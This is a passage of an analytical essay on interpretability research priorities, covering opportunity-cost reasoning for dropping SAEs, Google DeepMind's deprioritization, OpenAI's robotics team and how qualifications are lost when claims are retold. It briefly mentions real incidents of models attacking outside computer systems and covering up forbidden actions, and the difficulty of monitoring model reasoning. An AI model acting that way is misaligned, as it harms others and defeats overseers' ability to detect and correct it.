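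Much of their disagreement is about whether engineering helps on balance. Ngo is unsure whether most of it does any good, and considers interpretability one of only about two parts of AI safety that are robustly beneficial. Shah accepts that any of this work could backfire but thinks that, taken together, it greatly reduces the risk. He argues that many different efforts should improve the odds of success unless success is already nearly certain or nearly hopeless. So he finds it odd that Ngo puts the chance of catastrophe below 50% and still expects so little from engineering.

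Another commenter pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that created the danger. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had been trying to understand cognition, and that the field paused this effort when it turned to deep learning and more measurable results.

### Developments in 2026

Anthropic's team moved closer to Google DeepMind's theory of change in 2026, for reasons that may make different tools more useful. Lindsey cited Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also noted that OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Google DeepMind's team recommends trying simple methods first, including reading a model's reasoning. As that reasoning becomes less informative, researchers who follow this recommendation will turn to the model's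 internals more often. Lindsey's team also has to explain real incidents in which models attacked outside computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" at the time.

Other people became more hopeful about the ambitious goal. Google DeepMind's team had listed superposition among the reasons near-complete reverse-engineering seemed far out of reach. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Researchers had originally found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the image model that had seemed tangled. After ordinary architecture changes that left the model's size and training data the same, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability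 Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* that OpenAI had discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

If Cammarata is right, the team has one fewer obstacle, but others remain, such as the long chains of reasoning and tool use that modern models depend on. Even with the same goals, a pragmatic team might still have reason to put more effort into ambitious work, because that work would be more likely to succeed. SAEs would not necessarily benefit, because Cammarata's view also weakens the original case for them.

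## Opportunity cost: how a method that works can still be dropped

A team that has settled on its goals still has to weigh each method against the other work it could do. A simple formula makes the comparison explicit:

$$V_A(M) = \sum_g w_A(g) \times \Delta(M, g)$$

The weight $w_A(g)$ that team A gives to goal $g$ depends on the team's theory of change. $\Delta(M, g)$ is the gain toward that goal from one more researcher-year on method M. The value to A of that extra researcher-year, $V_A(M)$, is the sum of the gains toward each goal, each multiplied by the goal's weight.

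Team A should drop M if some alternative has a higher value, even when $V_A(M)$ is positive. An outsider who hears of the decision and trusts A's judgment therefore learns that M ranks below an alternative, but not whether M has any value.

### Two teams with different goals

Two hypothetical teams are choosing between SAEs and linear probes. Both teams want to monitor models for known kinds of harm and to discover problems nobody has thought of. In the table, a gain of 0.05 means one researcher-year covers 5% of the distance to the goal. All the numbers are invented.

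| | Gain toward monitoring | Gain toward discovery | Value to team A | Value to team B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.018 | 0.042 |
| Linear probes | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.042 | 0.018 |

Team A gives monitoring a weight of 0.8 and discovery a weight of 0.2. SAEs are worth 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.018 to A, while probes are worth 0.042. Team B swaps the weights, so SAEs are worth 0.042 to B and probes 0.018. A therefore drops SAEs and B drops probes, although the teams agree about what each method can do.

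Anyone who accepts these gains can infer from A's choice that A gives monitoring more than half the weight. They learn about A's goals from the announcement, but nothing new about SAEs.

Even if SAEs became three times as good for discovery, A would still prefer probes, because it cares so little about discovery. SAEs would have to become four times as good for monitoring just to match probes.

### Crowding and the next researcher

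Now suppose many people take up SAE research. They do the easiest and most valuable work first, so the next person can add only 0.003 toward monitoring and 0.015 toward discovery. The value B would get from one more person's work on SAEs falls from 0.042 to 0.0126. That is less than the 0.018 it would get from probes, so B switches too, even though SAEs work as well as before.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in December 2025 that less explored areas have more easy discoveries left, and that it was much easier to have a massive impact by studying reasoning models than SAEs.

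B's second decision is closer than A's. A would still be right to choose probes if SAE research were worth twice what A thinks, but B should have stayed with it if it were worth even one and a half times what B thinks. Teams seldom say how close a decision was, and they may not know, since nobody can measure these gains precisely.

Crowding also makes a method's record a poor guide to whether more people should work on it. Suppose ten people work on SAEs for a year. By B's weights, the first adds 0.042, the tenth adds 0.0126, and the contributions in between fall in equal steps. The ninth and tenth people would do more good on probes, where each would add 0.018. The marginal value of SAE work, which is what the next person would add, is therefore too low to justify recruiting an eleventh, even though the average contribution of the first ten, 0.0273, is well above 0.018.

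In this example, the field is over-invested in SAEs by two people, who should move to probes. The other eight should carry on, which is why a sensible team may cut back on a method without abandoning it. By A's weights, however, all ten should move, because even the first person's year on SAEs is worth less to A than a year on probes. Both calculations assume that probe research isn't crowded. If it were, fewer people should move.

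A field can become over-invested without anyone joining it. If new experiments halved B's estimate of what each of the ten people adds, only the first two should stay. This is closer to the argument Smith and colleagues made in March 2025, which was based mainly on lower hopes for SAEs.

Estimates of this kind are very hard to make. The Google DeepMind team found it "pretty hard to tell" whether ambitious reverse-engineering was overcrowded. Its impression was that most of the field favored curiosity-driven basic science, but it was less sure how many people were trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Its claim was therefore about the marginal researcher, who it thought would probably achieve more by working on safety-relevant tasks with modern models. It still wanted some people to pursue reverse-engineering.

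Such advice stops applying if enough people follow it, because the gains in the neglected area also shrink as researchers move there. The team wrote that it looked forward to a time when it no longer considered its pragmatic approach neglected.

The gain from a year's work should also include what researchers learn about whether the method deserves another year. By this standard, some of the team's early SAE work was worth less than it might have been. The team later felt that it had learned little in the six months after Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* about whether SAEs could make any activation readable, and thought it would have progressed much faster with proxy tasks. So the value of a researcher-year depends partly on how the team spends it, and a team may drop a method that it could instead have studied better.

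### Comparative advantage

Some teams can add more than others with a year's work on a method, though we have assumed otherwise so far. Google DeepMind's team, for example, was better placed than others to do SAE research after it built Gemma Scope. Whether such a team should keep working on the method depends on what else it could do.

Suppose a company team and a university team each have one researcher-year, and the two kinds of research matter equally. The gains in this example are also invented.

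| | Gain from SAE research | Gain from research on reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Company team | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| University team | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The company team is better at both topics. If it works on SAEs while the university team works on reasoning models, they add 0.05 between them. If they swap topics, they add 0.09. If both work on the same topic, they add 0.07, whichever topic it is. So the company team should work on reasoning models and leave SAEs to the university team, even though the university team is worse at them.

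Economists call this comparative advantage. A team has a comparative advantage in a kind of work if it gives up less than others do to produce the same amount. The company team gives up 0.06 of progress on reasoning models to gain 0.04 on SAEs, while the university team gives up only 0.01 to gain 0.03.

Google DeepMind's team uses the term more loosely, to mean things it is unusually good at. Its list includes working with a model's internals, investigating in depth why a model behaved as it did, and using tools such as SAEs to find the main causes of a particular behavior. The skills it gained from SAE research therefore remained an advantage after it deprioritized that research, and it planned to apply them to other problems.

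The team also considers its access to frontier models, their training data and a lot of computing power. Few outsiders have all of these. A Google DeepMind researcher who spends a year improving SAEs on small open models may be giving up work that hardly anyone else could do, whereas a student without such access gives up much less.

Access can matter more than the choice of method. The Google DeepMind team noted that Lindsey's group at Anthropic has a high chance of finding something interesting because it is among the first to study the internals of each new frontier model and can see private training records. The team considered this a good reason for Lindsey's group to explore more freely than they would advise most researchers to.

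### Why Google DeepMind released more SAEs

In December 2025, the same month it announced its pragmatic turn, Google DeepMind's interpretability team released Gemma Scope 2, a free collection of SAEs and related tools for the Gemma 3 models. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the project required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters. As far as the company knew, it was the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab to date.

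Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 collection covers every layer of all five sizes of Gemma 3, in both the original and chat versions. Yet in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team repeated that it had deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs, though it hoped the collection would be useful to the community.

A team can deprioritize inventing better SAEs and still supply SAEs for other people to use without contradicting itself, because the two activities have different values. In the technical paper *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) wrote that they were less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures, but still interested in using SAEs for practical tasks such as debugging strange behavior, and in tracing large circuits inside models.

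The enormous figures are also a misleading measure of effort, because they describe storage and computation, while the formula above is based on researchers' time. The team largely kept the training method from the first Gemma Scope and adapted its existing code. Six people wrote the paper, and one of them, Callum McDougall, did most of the work on the project.

The work also included new research on how to train SAE-like tools, which is close to the "fundamental" research that the team had deprioritized. Some of the new tools span several layers of a model and take much more compute to train, so the researchers developed a way to build them from tools they had already trained on single layers.

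McDougall and colleagues note that training a comprehensive collection of SAEs is expensive compared with making steering vectors or probes. The strongest reason for the release is that a large company can pay for this training once, and researchers who could never have afforded it can then use the collection for free.

The formula can include this benefit. Suppose the release takes one researcher-year and moves each of 200 outside researchers 0.002 closer to the discovery goal, for a total gain of 0.4. Even team A, which gives discovery a weight of only 0.2, would value the release at 0.08, nearly twice as much as a year spent on probes. These numbers are invented and leave out the cost of computing, which was presumably large. The example shows that the release and the deprioritization are compatible, but not how Google DeepMind weighed them.

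A release like this can also change which method is best for other researchers. Google DeepMind's team advises researchers to try simple methods first, but adds that what counts as simple depends on what they already have. The team thinks researchers with access to trained cross-layer transcoders should treat them as a standard tool if they are easy to use. These transcoders are related to SAEs and helped reveal a model's plan for a rhyme. Gemma Scope 2 includes them for the two smallest Gemma 3 models.

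The team thought the field was over-invested in SAEs, but free SAEs make SAE research easier to enter and could draw in still more people. The technical paper encourages some of them to do the kind of work the team thinks is missing. Its open problems include finding practical tasks on which SAEs can be compared with simple baselines, and comparing SAE steering with steering vectors.

But the list also includes basic questions about SAEs, such as why a broad concept in a small SAE often splits into several narrower ones in a larger SAE. The team was offering outsiders some of the research it had chosen to do less of. That makes sense if outsiders give up less by doing it, since they need only open models and the free SAEs.

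### OpenAI's robotics team

In 2019, OpenAI demonstrated a robotic hand that could solve a Rubik's Cube. It succeeded only about 20% to 60% of the time, but it could cope with a glove or with having some of its fingers tied together. A year later, the company closed the team that had built it. VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team* quotes a spokesperson who dated the decision to October 2020. The public learned of it in June 2021, when Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who had led the team, mentioned it in a podcast episode, Gradient Dissent's *What could make AI conscious?*

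Zaremba still believed "quite strongly" in the team's approach. He thought OpenAI would have continued with it if it had been a robotics company, but its mission was to build AGI. In terms of the formula, he was saying that different weights would have led to a different decision.

He also described problems with robotics itself. The team had expected to get very far with self-generated data and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, but it turned out to need much more data than it had. Meanwhile, language models were benefiting from pre-training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text before it specializes. Zaremba said that pre-training provided "100X cheaper IQ points", but nobody had comparable data for robots.

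The hundredfold figure is surely a loose estimate, but it explains why the opportunity cost of robotics had risen. Language models had become a much better use of the same researchers, even though the robotic hand had not become any worse. The approach OpenAI turned to led to ChatGPT in late 2022, so the decision looks good in hindsight, at least by OpenAI's own goals.

OpenAI may have had other reasons. Its spokesperson said that other approaches had led to faster progress, such as reinforcement learning with human feedback, in which people's judgments guide a model's training. VentureBeat suggested that money might have mattered, because robotics is expensive and OpenAI had begun to sell access to its language models. Zaremba didn't mention money when he explained the decision, but the formula can include it as another goal with its own weight.

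Zaremba said robotics might become promising again with a natural way to collect a lot of data, or with a video model as powerful as the text models of the time. He warned that such a video model would need far more computation and might be too large to control a robot in real time. He preferred fields with one or two unsolved problems, and robotics had several.

Shao's *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (2026) reports that OpenAI rebuilt a robotics team in 2024. TMTPost's *OpenAI Builds Humanoid Robotics Lab, Expands More Than Fourfold Since Launch* (2026) describes a laboratory, opened in February 2025, where about 100 people were collecting data and a robotic arm was learning household tasks. At the start of 2026, OpenAI's researchers also expected to make progress in robotics by building on models such as Sora, its video generator. The new effort thus pursued both developments Zaremba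 had hoped for. The prospects for robotics had changed, so OpenAI's return does not imply that it was wrong to leave.

*Sam Altman Revives OpenAI’s Robotics Ambitions in Hiring Push* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was still recruiting for the robotics team in May 2026. By November, OpenAI had disbanded the team again. Shao reports that the robotics researchers joined the main research team, while the hardware and applied robotics staff joined its larger applied division. OpenAI said it wanted to speed up its work on robots, because general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra had proved able to control them directly.

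This explanation has some independent support. Radar Digital's *OpenAI dissolves robotics team and redistributes researchers* (2026) cites an October study by the chipmaker Nvidia, in which an agent based on GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 74.8% of attempts to handle objects in a simulation, compared with 51.0% for the best specialized model. The study did not show that the general model was better on physical robots, where slow responses and high computing costs could be serious problems.

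If OpenAI's account is right, the two closures happened for different reasons. In 2020, it moved people away from robots because it had a better route to AGI. In 2026, it still wanted to build robots but decided that a separate team was no longer the best way to do so.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in presenting the second closure this way. Shao notes that the company was under pressure to control its costs, and that Altman had told staff the previous year to abandon "side quests". OpenAI had also registered a booth at a major robotics conference that week, but Shao found it empty. Altman aims to show the company's humanoid robot in public in 2027, which would be better evidence of its commitment than its statements about the reorganization.

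## How the conditions are lost when the claim is passed on

People often hear about a lab's decision from an essay, a podcast or a chatbot rather than from the lab. A retelling can change who made the decision, what they would do less of, and how final the decision was. It can also leave out the task a result came from, the rival method, or the time limit. All of these changes and omissions happened to Google DeepMind's March 2025 decision or to the results behind it, and some began with the team itself.

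### Two wordings of one essay

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that the field had achieved almost nothing and should get fewer resources. The essay appeared in AI Frontiers, an AI commentary publication, and exists in two versions with different wording. Both are dated 15 May 2025, with no explanation of the difference.

The newsletter copy of the essay opens with the news that Google DeepMind was "deprioritizing its work on mechanistic interpretability". The website copy instead describes "Google DeepMind researchers" as deprioritizing work on SAEs, "their leading approach to mechanistic interpretability".

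| Condition | March 2025 announcement | Newsletter copy | Website copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The interpretability team | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind researchers |
| What they would do less of | Fundamental SAE research | Mechanistic interpretability | Work on SAEs |
| For how long | "For the moment" | Not stated | Not stated |
| What would happen to existing SAEs | They remain a tool | Not stated | Not stated |
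| Task in the test | Detecting harmful requests | The same, later in the essay | The same, later in the essay |
| Rival method | Linear probes | "A simple baseline" | "A simple baseline" |

The newsletter wording misdescribes the announcement. The team planned to move from SAEs to other interpretability research, and it still considered interpreting the concepts in a model's activations a crucial problem. The wording fits the team's December 2025 pivot somewhat better, though that pivot came more than six months after the essay. Hendrycks and Hiscott define mechanistic interpretability by its aim of reverse-engineering AI systems, and by December the team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its guiding aim.

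The wording on the AI Frontiers website is much closer. "Leading approach" is fair, because SAEs had been the team's main focus in 2024. But without the word "fundamental", a reader could think the team meant to stop using SAEs.

Both openings then mention Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had called for more work on mechanistic interpretability in April 2025. Two leading companies seem to disagree about a whole field in the newsletter copy, but their positions are compatible in the website copy, since someone can lose confidence in SAEs and still want more interpretability research.

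Further down, both copies call SAEs "the field that DeepMind recently deprioritized". Readers of the newsletter copy have to read that far to work out that the decision was about SAEs.

### The decision as evidence

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue, without relying on Google DeepMind, that AI models are complex systems, which scientists usually understand from the top down. Meteorologists, for example, don't predict the weather by tracking every molecule. They add that a frontier model's weights fill terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to grasp would leave out most of the unusual cases, where the risks often arise.

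They also point to the field's record. In a 2020 study, saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that seem to matter to a model, barely changed when researchers randomized some of the model's layers. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern until researchers tried a different set of sentences. Researchers at DeepMind spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task, and those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. SAEs are the last of the five examples.

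Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which studies and adjusts patterns of activity across many neurons. They have used it themselves, so they have some stake in it. They want to scale mechanistic interpretability down, though not stop it entirely, and to assume for planning purposes that it will not work out. This is a version of claim 4, that a field spends too much on a method, applied here to all of mechanistic interpretability.

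Google DeepMind's decision gives this conclusion only limited support. The team made the decision partly because SAEs had performed worse than linear probes, so anyone who treats the decision and that result as separate evidence is partly counting the same result twice. The decision adds the team's judgment about what to do next, which was other interpretability research. The team also said it was particularly excited about using SAEs to investigate mysterious behavior in models, which is hard to reconcile with Hendrycks and Hiscott's view that the returns from interpretability had been "roughly nonexistent".

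They probably weakened their own case by not mentioning that the "simple baseline" was a linear probe. A linear probe reads a pattern spread across many neurons, so it is much closer to representation engineering than to the study of individual neurons and circuits. Naming it would have made the result an example of the kind of approach they were recommending.

### Stronger verbs and missing tasks

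A reader then shared the essay in a forum post, *SAE vs. RepE*, and described it as a criticism of Anthropic's focus on SAEs, although the essay criticized the whole field. The reader thought SAEs had produced some encouraging results, but asked whether the criticism was valid and "focus should no longer be put into SAEs". After two retellings, a team's decision to do less of one kind of SAE research for a while had become a question about whether anyone should work on SAEs at all.

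The verb is even stronger in the essay's subtitle, where mechanistic interpretability "has failed to provide insight into AI behavior". This is Hendrycks and Hiscott's own judgment, but in both copies it appears directly above the news about Google DeepMind, so a hurried reader could easily read the lab's decision as an admission of failure.

A commenter soon replied to the forum post and restored several of the conditions. They wrote that the answer depended on the research, and that applying SAEs to one more model was less interesting than fixing known problems with SAEs or comparing them with strong baselines on specific tasks. They also linked to the team's original post.

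Retelling a result can also make a method sound better than it is. When Wiblin interviewed Nanda in July 2025, he asked about a result that probes could detect harmful intentions in an AI 99.9% of the time. In the 80,000 Hours transcript, Nanda replies that this is technically true but that people will probably be much more impressed than they should be. The probes detected that a user wanted something harmful, not that the model did. People had also had little opportunity to try to fool such probes, which they would have if a company relied on them.

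The figure presumably comes from the linear probe's AUROC of about 0.999, which is not the share of harmful prompts the probe would catch. Despite Nanda's correction, the transcript's heading for this part of the conversation is "Probes can cheaply detect harmful intentions in AIs".

Even careful retellings lose a lot if there are several of them. Suppose a verdict has five conditions: who decided, for what goal, on which task, against which alternative and for how long. If each retelling keeps each condition with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that all five survive $n$ retellings is

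$$p^{5n}.$$

With $p = 0.9$, the chance is 59% after one retelling, 35% after two and 21% after three. The value of $p$ is invented, and real losses are not independent, since a writer in a hurry may drop several conditions at once. The calculation also assumes that nobody goes back to the original, although the commenter on the forum post did.

### The speakers' own part

The team's own title, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, already leaves out the conditions "fundamental" and "for the moment", which both appear in the summary below it. The full title identifies the post as an update from the interpretability team, but only in parentheses at the end, where it is easy to cut.

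The title also joins an experiment to a decision with the word "and". Readers will naturally assume that the experiment was the reason for the decision, but the team considered its probing results too weak to justify the change on their own. In the exchange that Marks copied, Nanda called it "kinda awkward" to convey his overall change of mind along with research that was only one factor in it. The team could have published the two separately, but then people who read about the decision would have had less evidence to check.

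The summary is also slightly stronger than the text it summarizes, because Smith and colleagues left "any time soon" out of their doubt that SAEs would be a game-changer. But they included their most important qualification, that SAEs are not useless, in both the summary and the full text. The person who chose the post for the forum LessWrong's curated list praised it for seeming well-calibrated about how much to conclude. A reader of the whole post could find the conditions without much trouble.

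Nanda is blunter when he speaks. In his December 2025 talk, he said that ambitious reverse-engineering, which had long excited interpretability researchers, had been "basically fucking useless". He was discussing only the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, and later in the talk he praised SAEs for generating hypotheses. Anyone who repeats only the blunt phrase makes a remark about one task sound like a judgment of a whole research program.

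Nanda's words in the July 2025 interview changed twice as people passed them on. He said that the ambitious vision "just hasn't worked out very well", but that he didn't want people to conclude that they should give up on the field or massively scale down investment in it. Two months earlier, Hendrycks and Hiscott had recommended scaling it down. The outline of the interview also includes reasons why interpretability is probably too popular compared with other alignment research, so Nanda's view was not simply the opposite of theirs.

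Wiblin wrote in his summary that the most ambitious vision Nanda "once dreamed of is probably dead". "Dead" is stronger than anything in Nanda's own sentence, but Wiblin limited the claim to the most ambitious vision and made clear that it had been Nanda's. An anonymous page of notes on the episode, *Neel Nanda on the Race to Read AI Minds*, attributes Nanda's hope to the whole field, referring to "the field's most ambitious dreams".

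The same notes also exaggerate in the other direction. Wiblin had called interpretability one of the best tools available, but in the notes it may be "our best hope" for getting through the arrival of AGI safely, which is close to the view Nanda had been trying to correct.

### Citations

Most research on how claims change as people pass them on comes from medicine and psychology. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), the neurologist Steven Greenberg traced the claim that beta amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, builds up in the muscle fibers of people with inclusion body myositis and injures them. He collected the 242 papers that discussed the claim and the 675 citations they used to support their statements about it.

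Four papers with original data supported the claim, and six weakened or contradicted it. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers. The claim spread mostly through papers with no data on it, which Greenberg calls amplification. He counted more than 220,000 chains of supportive citations, and 95% of them ran through four review papers by one research group.

Some authors cited a paper but changed its meaning, which Greenberg calls citation diversion. One paper had found none of the relevant proteins in three of five patients and only a few affected fibers in the other two, but three later papers cited it as confirming the claim. Other authors presented a guess as fact. A paper had suggested that certain deposits "may represent early changes", and a later one cited it for the unqualified statement that the deposits came first.

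The newsletter wording of Hendrycks and Hiscott's essay resembles citation diversion, because it refers to a real announcement but gives it much wider implications. Amplification is also a risk, because someone who comes across Google DeepMind's decision in an essay, a forum post and a podcast may think the evidence against SAEs is growing, when all three concern the same decision by one team.

Negative results hardly spread in Greenberg's network, and he suggests this is because people find little to say about something an experiment failed to show. Unlike these, the negative result on SAEs spread well, probably because it came with a prominent lab's change of direction, which gave people something to write about.

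Greenberg followed only one claim, so his percentages can't show how common these distortions are. Other researchers later applied his method to studies of surgery for bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* reports that an article questioning whether the surgery works received only two citations in a network built from 51 follow-up studies.

Such claims may also be hard to dislodge. *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking* gives examples that have spread for decades despite fundamental flaws, such as the idea that people have different learning styles. It suggests that a bias toward approving citations works against criticism of these claims. The story that Google DeepMind gave up on interpretability is much less entrenched, and a link to the original post is still enough to correct it.

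### Press releases

In *Association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) studied where exaggeration in health news begins. They compared each of 462 press releases, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the original paper and any news coverage, 668 stories in total. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it went beyond what the original paper said.

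| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories that contained it if the release did | News stories that contained it if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A stronger claim about causes | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| A stronger conclusion about humans from research on animals, cells or simulations | 36% | 86% | 10% |

The study was observational, so it can't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Journalists may have talked to the same enthusiastic scientists as the press officers. But if releases are the cause, the people closest to the research could prevent much of the distortion.

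They might not lose much attention by doing so. Releases with exaggerated advice got news coverage 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Caveats didn't seem to put journalists off either. Releases with a caveat about a causal claim got coverage somewhat more often than those without one, though few releases had such caveats.

Google DeepMind's team wrote its post itself, for other researchers, and had less reason than a university press office to make the work sound exciting. But the post's title and summary served as a press release, since many people will have read nothing else. The loss of "fundamental" began in the title, so it fits the pattern that Sumner and colleagues found. The newsletter wording doesn't fit that pattern, because nothing in the post suggests that the team was deprioritizing mechanistic interpretability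 as a whole. This exaggeration is like the 10% to 18% of news stories that went too far even though the press release had not.

### Generic statements

Conditions can also disappear through ordinary grammar. The developmental psychologist Callanan contrasts "What the 5-year-olds in this study did" with "What 5-year-olds do". The second is a generic, a statement about a whole category without specifying how many members it covers. According to UC Santa Cruz (2019), Jasmine DeJesus, Callanan and two colleagues analyzed nearly 1,150 psychology articles from 2015 and 2016 and found generic language in 89% of the research summaries.

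"SAEs underperform linear probes" is a general claim with no stated conditions. The team's summary used the past tense, "underperformed", which ties the result to a particular test. But the summary's next line makes a general claim in favor of linear probes, that they "are actually really good and cheap".

People accept generics on very little evidence, and generics are hard to refute. As Clelland and Haigh (2025) explain in *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research*, one caesarean birth disproves "all women give birth vaginally" but not "women give birth vaginally". Someone who believes that SAE probes generalize worse than linear probes can therefore treat Goodfire's success at Rakuten as an exception, which they couldn't do if the claim included "always".

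People also disagree about how much a generic covers. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Generics in science communication* with 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees. The researchers took 18 research conclusions, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", and worded each one as a generic, in the past tense or with a hedge. Participants rated how widely each conclusion applied, on a five-point scale from only the people in the study to all people.

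Psychologists rated the generics about 0.3 points lower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers rated them about 0.5 points lower. An expert who writes a generic may therefore mean a narrower claim than most readers take from it. When asked how to report a typical finding, 64% of participants chose "this study suggests", and 6% chose the bare generic.

The statements in this experiment were about people and their health, and experts in the "other" category, which included the humanities, didn't differ from laypeople. So the numbers don't transfer to AI research, though the mechanism plausibly does. An interpretability researcher who hears that SAEs don't work can fill in which SAEs and which tasks the speaker probably means, but a policymaker can't.

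### Summaries written by language models

Language models now do much of the retelling. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tested ten of them in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They checked 4,900 summaries of abstracts and articles from leading science and medical journals for three ways a summary could be broader than its source: replacing a quantified statement with a generic one, changing the past tense to the present, or turning a finding into a recommendation.

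The claim "SAE probes did worse than linear probes on one Gemma model" might become "SAEs do worse than linear probes", which makes the first two changes at once. The third change would turn it into "Researchers should stop using SAEs".

DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. The researchers also found that the odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times as high in summaries by language models as in summaries of the same medical articles that experts had written for a journal's digest.

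Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. When researchers asked ChatGPT-4o to summarize the abstracts, 65 of its summaries contained one, and the number rose to 80 when they told it to avoid inaccuracies. Claude models did best, and their summaries were not significantly broader than the originals. Setting a model's temperature to zero, which makes its output less random, also reduced overgeneralization considerably.

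These models all date from March 2025 or earlier, so the rates may be quite different today. The study also did not cover some of the conditions that matter most for a deprioritization, such as who made the decision and what they planned to do instead. A summary could pass all three of the study's checks and still attribute a team's decision to the whole company.

Peters and colleagues included two newer models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, in their 2026 experiment. Both rated generics as applying more widely than laypeople did, by about 0.25 and 0.5 points respectively, so their ratings were even further from the experts'. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic as the best way to report a finding 52% of the time, often because it was direct and easy for non-experts to understand. DeepSeek mostly preferred "this study suggests", as people did, so not all models prefer generics.

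AI research shows signs of a similar change. *SciZoom* (2026) compared abstracts in machine learning and language processing from before and after researchers began to use language models. Hedging language fell by 22.8%, while assertive language stayed about the same. This is consistent with models removing researchers' caution without adding confidence, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as stronger competition for attention. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI tools changed the meaning of a text when asked only to correct its grammar.

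*Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, in some fields, a language model judged a paper's main result to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion. The study covered only one model and a few journals from a single publisher. Google DeepMind's post would present the same problem, because a chatbot that read only the summary would find "for the moment" but not the team's uncertainty about which of SAEs' flaws could be fixed.

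## When a lab's verdict holds for other teams too

Reading every verdict as relative to someone's goals could let supporters defend a method forever, even if it worked nowhere. For example, supporters of SAEs can answer a poor test result by saying it was the wrong test, and a leading lab's decision to cut back on SAEs by saying the lab wants something else.

To prevent this, supporters should have to say what the method is good for. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, 2026) argues that interpretability methods must generate claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. It seems fair to hold claims about the methods to the same standard. Nobody can refute "SAEs are useful for something", but "auditors with an SAE will find a hidden goal sooner than auditors who search the training data" could turn out to be false.

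Readers can also separate the parts of a verdict that depend on the lab's goals from the parts that don't. A team with other priorities can reject Google DeepMind's ranking of research projects for that reason, but its priorities only affect how much the flaws in SAEs matter, not whether they exist.

### Flaws that every team inherits

An SAE's copy of a model's activations is never exact. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a finding that the errors can make a model perform about as badly as one trained with only 10% as much computation. Larger SAEs make smaller errors, but *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a trend in which the error levels off above zero. Google DeepMind's team wrote in December 2025 that larger SAEs pick up concepts that smaller ones missed, but the error "shows no signs of going away".

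The usual score can hide much of this error. Researchers report how much of the variance in the activations an SAE explains, and language models often produce a few enormous activation values that put most of the variance along a single direction. An SAE that copies this direction well gets an excellent score whatever it does elsewhere. If the direction holds a share $w$ of the variance and the SAE copies it almost perfectly, then

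$$\text{share unexplained elsewhere} \approx \frac{\text{share unexplained overall}}{1 - w}.$$

When the dominant direction's share of the variance, $w$, is 99%, an SAE that leaves 0.2% of the total variance unexplained is missing about 20% of the variance outside that direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found a more extreme case in Qwen-2.5-7B, where their SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

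They also tried removing the dominant direction before training the SAE and adding it back afterwards, which cut the remaining error by 34% in Qwen but by less than 5% in the other models they tested. So the misleading score is easy to fix, but this method leaves most of the error in place.

The repair helped more with another problem. When researchers train two SAEs on the same model from different random starting points, many latents in one have no counterpart in the other. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 latents that mattered most to the model's predictions had no counterpart. After the repair, at least 73% of the top 50 had one in each affected model. The two Gemma 2 models barely had this problem before the repair, so the problem probably doesn't explain the harmful-intent result, which came from Gemma 2 9B.

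Across all latents, however, the share with a match stayed between 44% and 68%. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that the unstable latents together span much the same subspace in every run. That helps someone who uses the SAE as a whole, but not an auditor who wants to know whether a particular latent would reappear if the SAE were retrained. The auditor can't rely on good test scores either. According to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an SAE trained on 5 million words and word pieces behaves much like one trained on 500 million, but this doesn't guarantee that its latents are reproducible.

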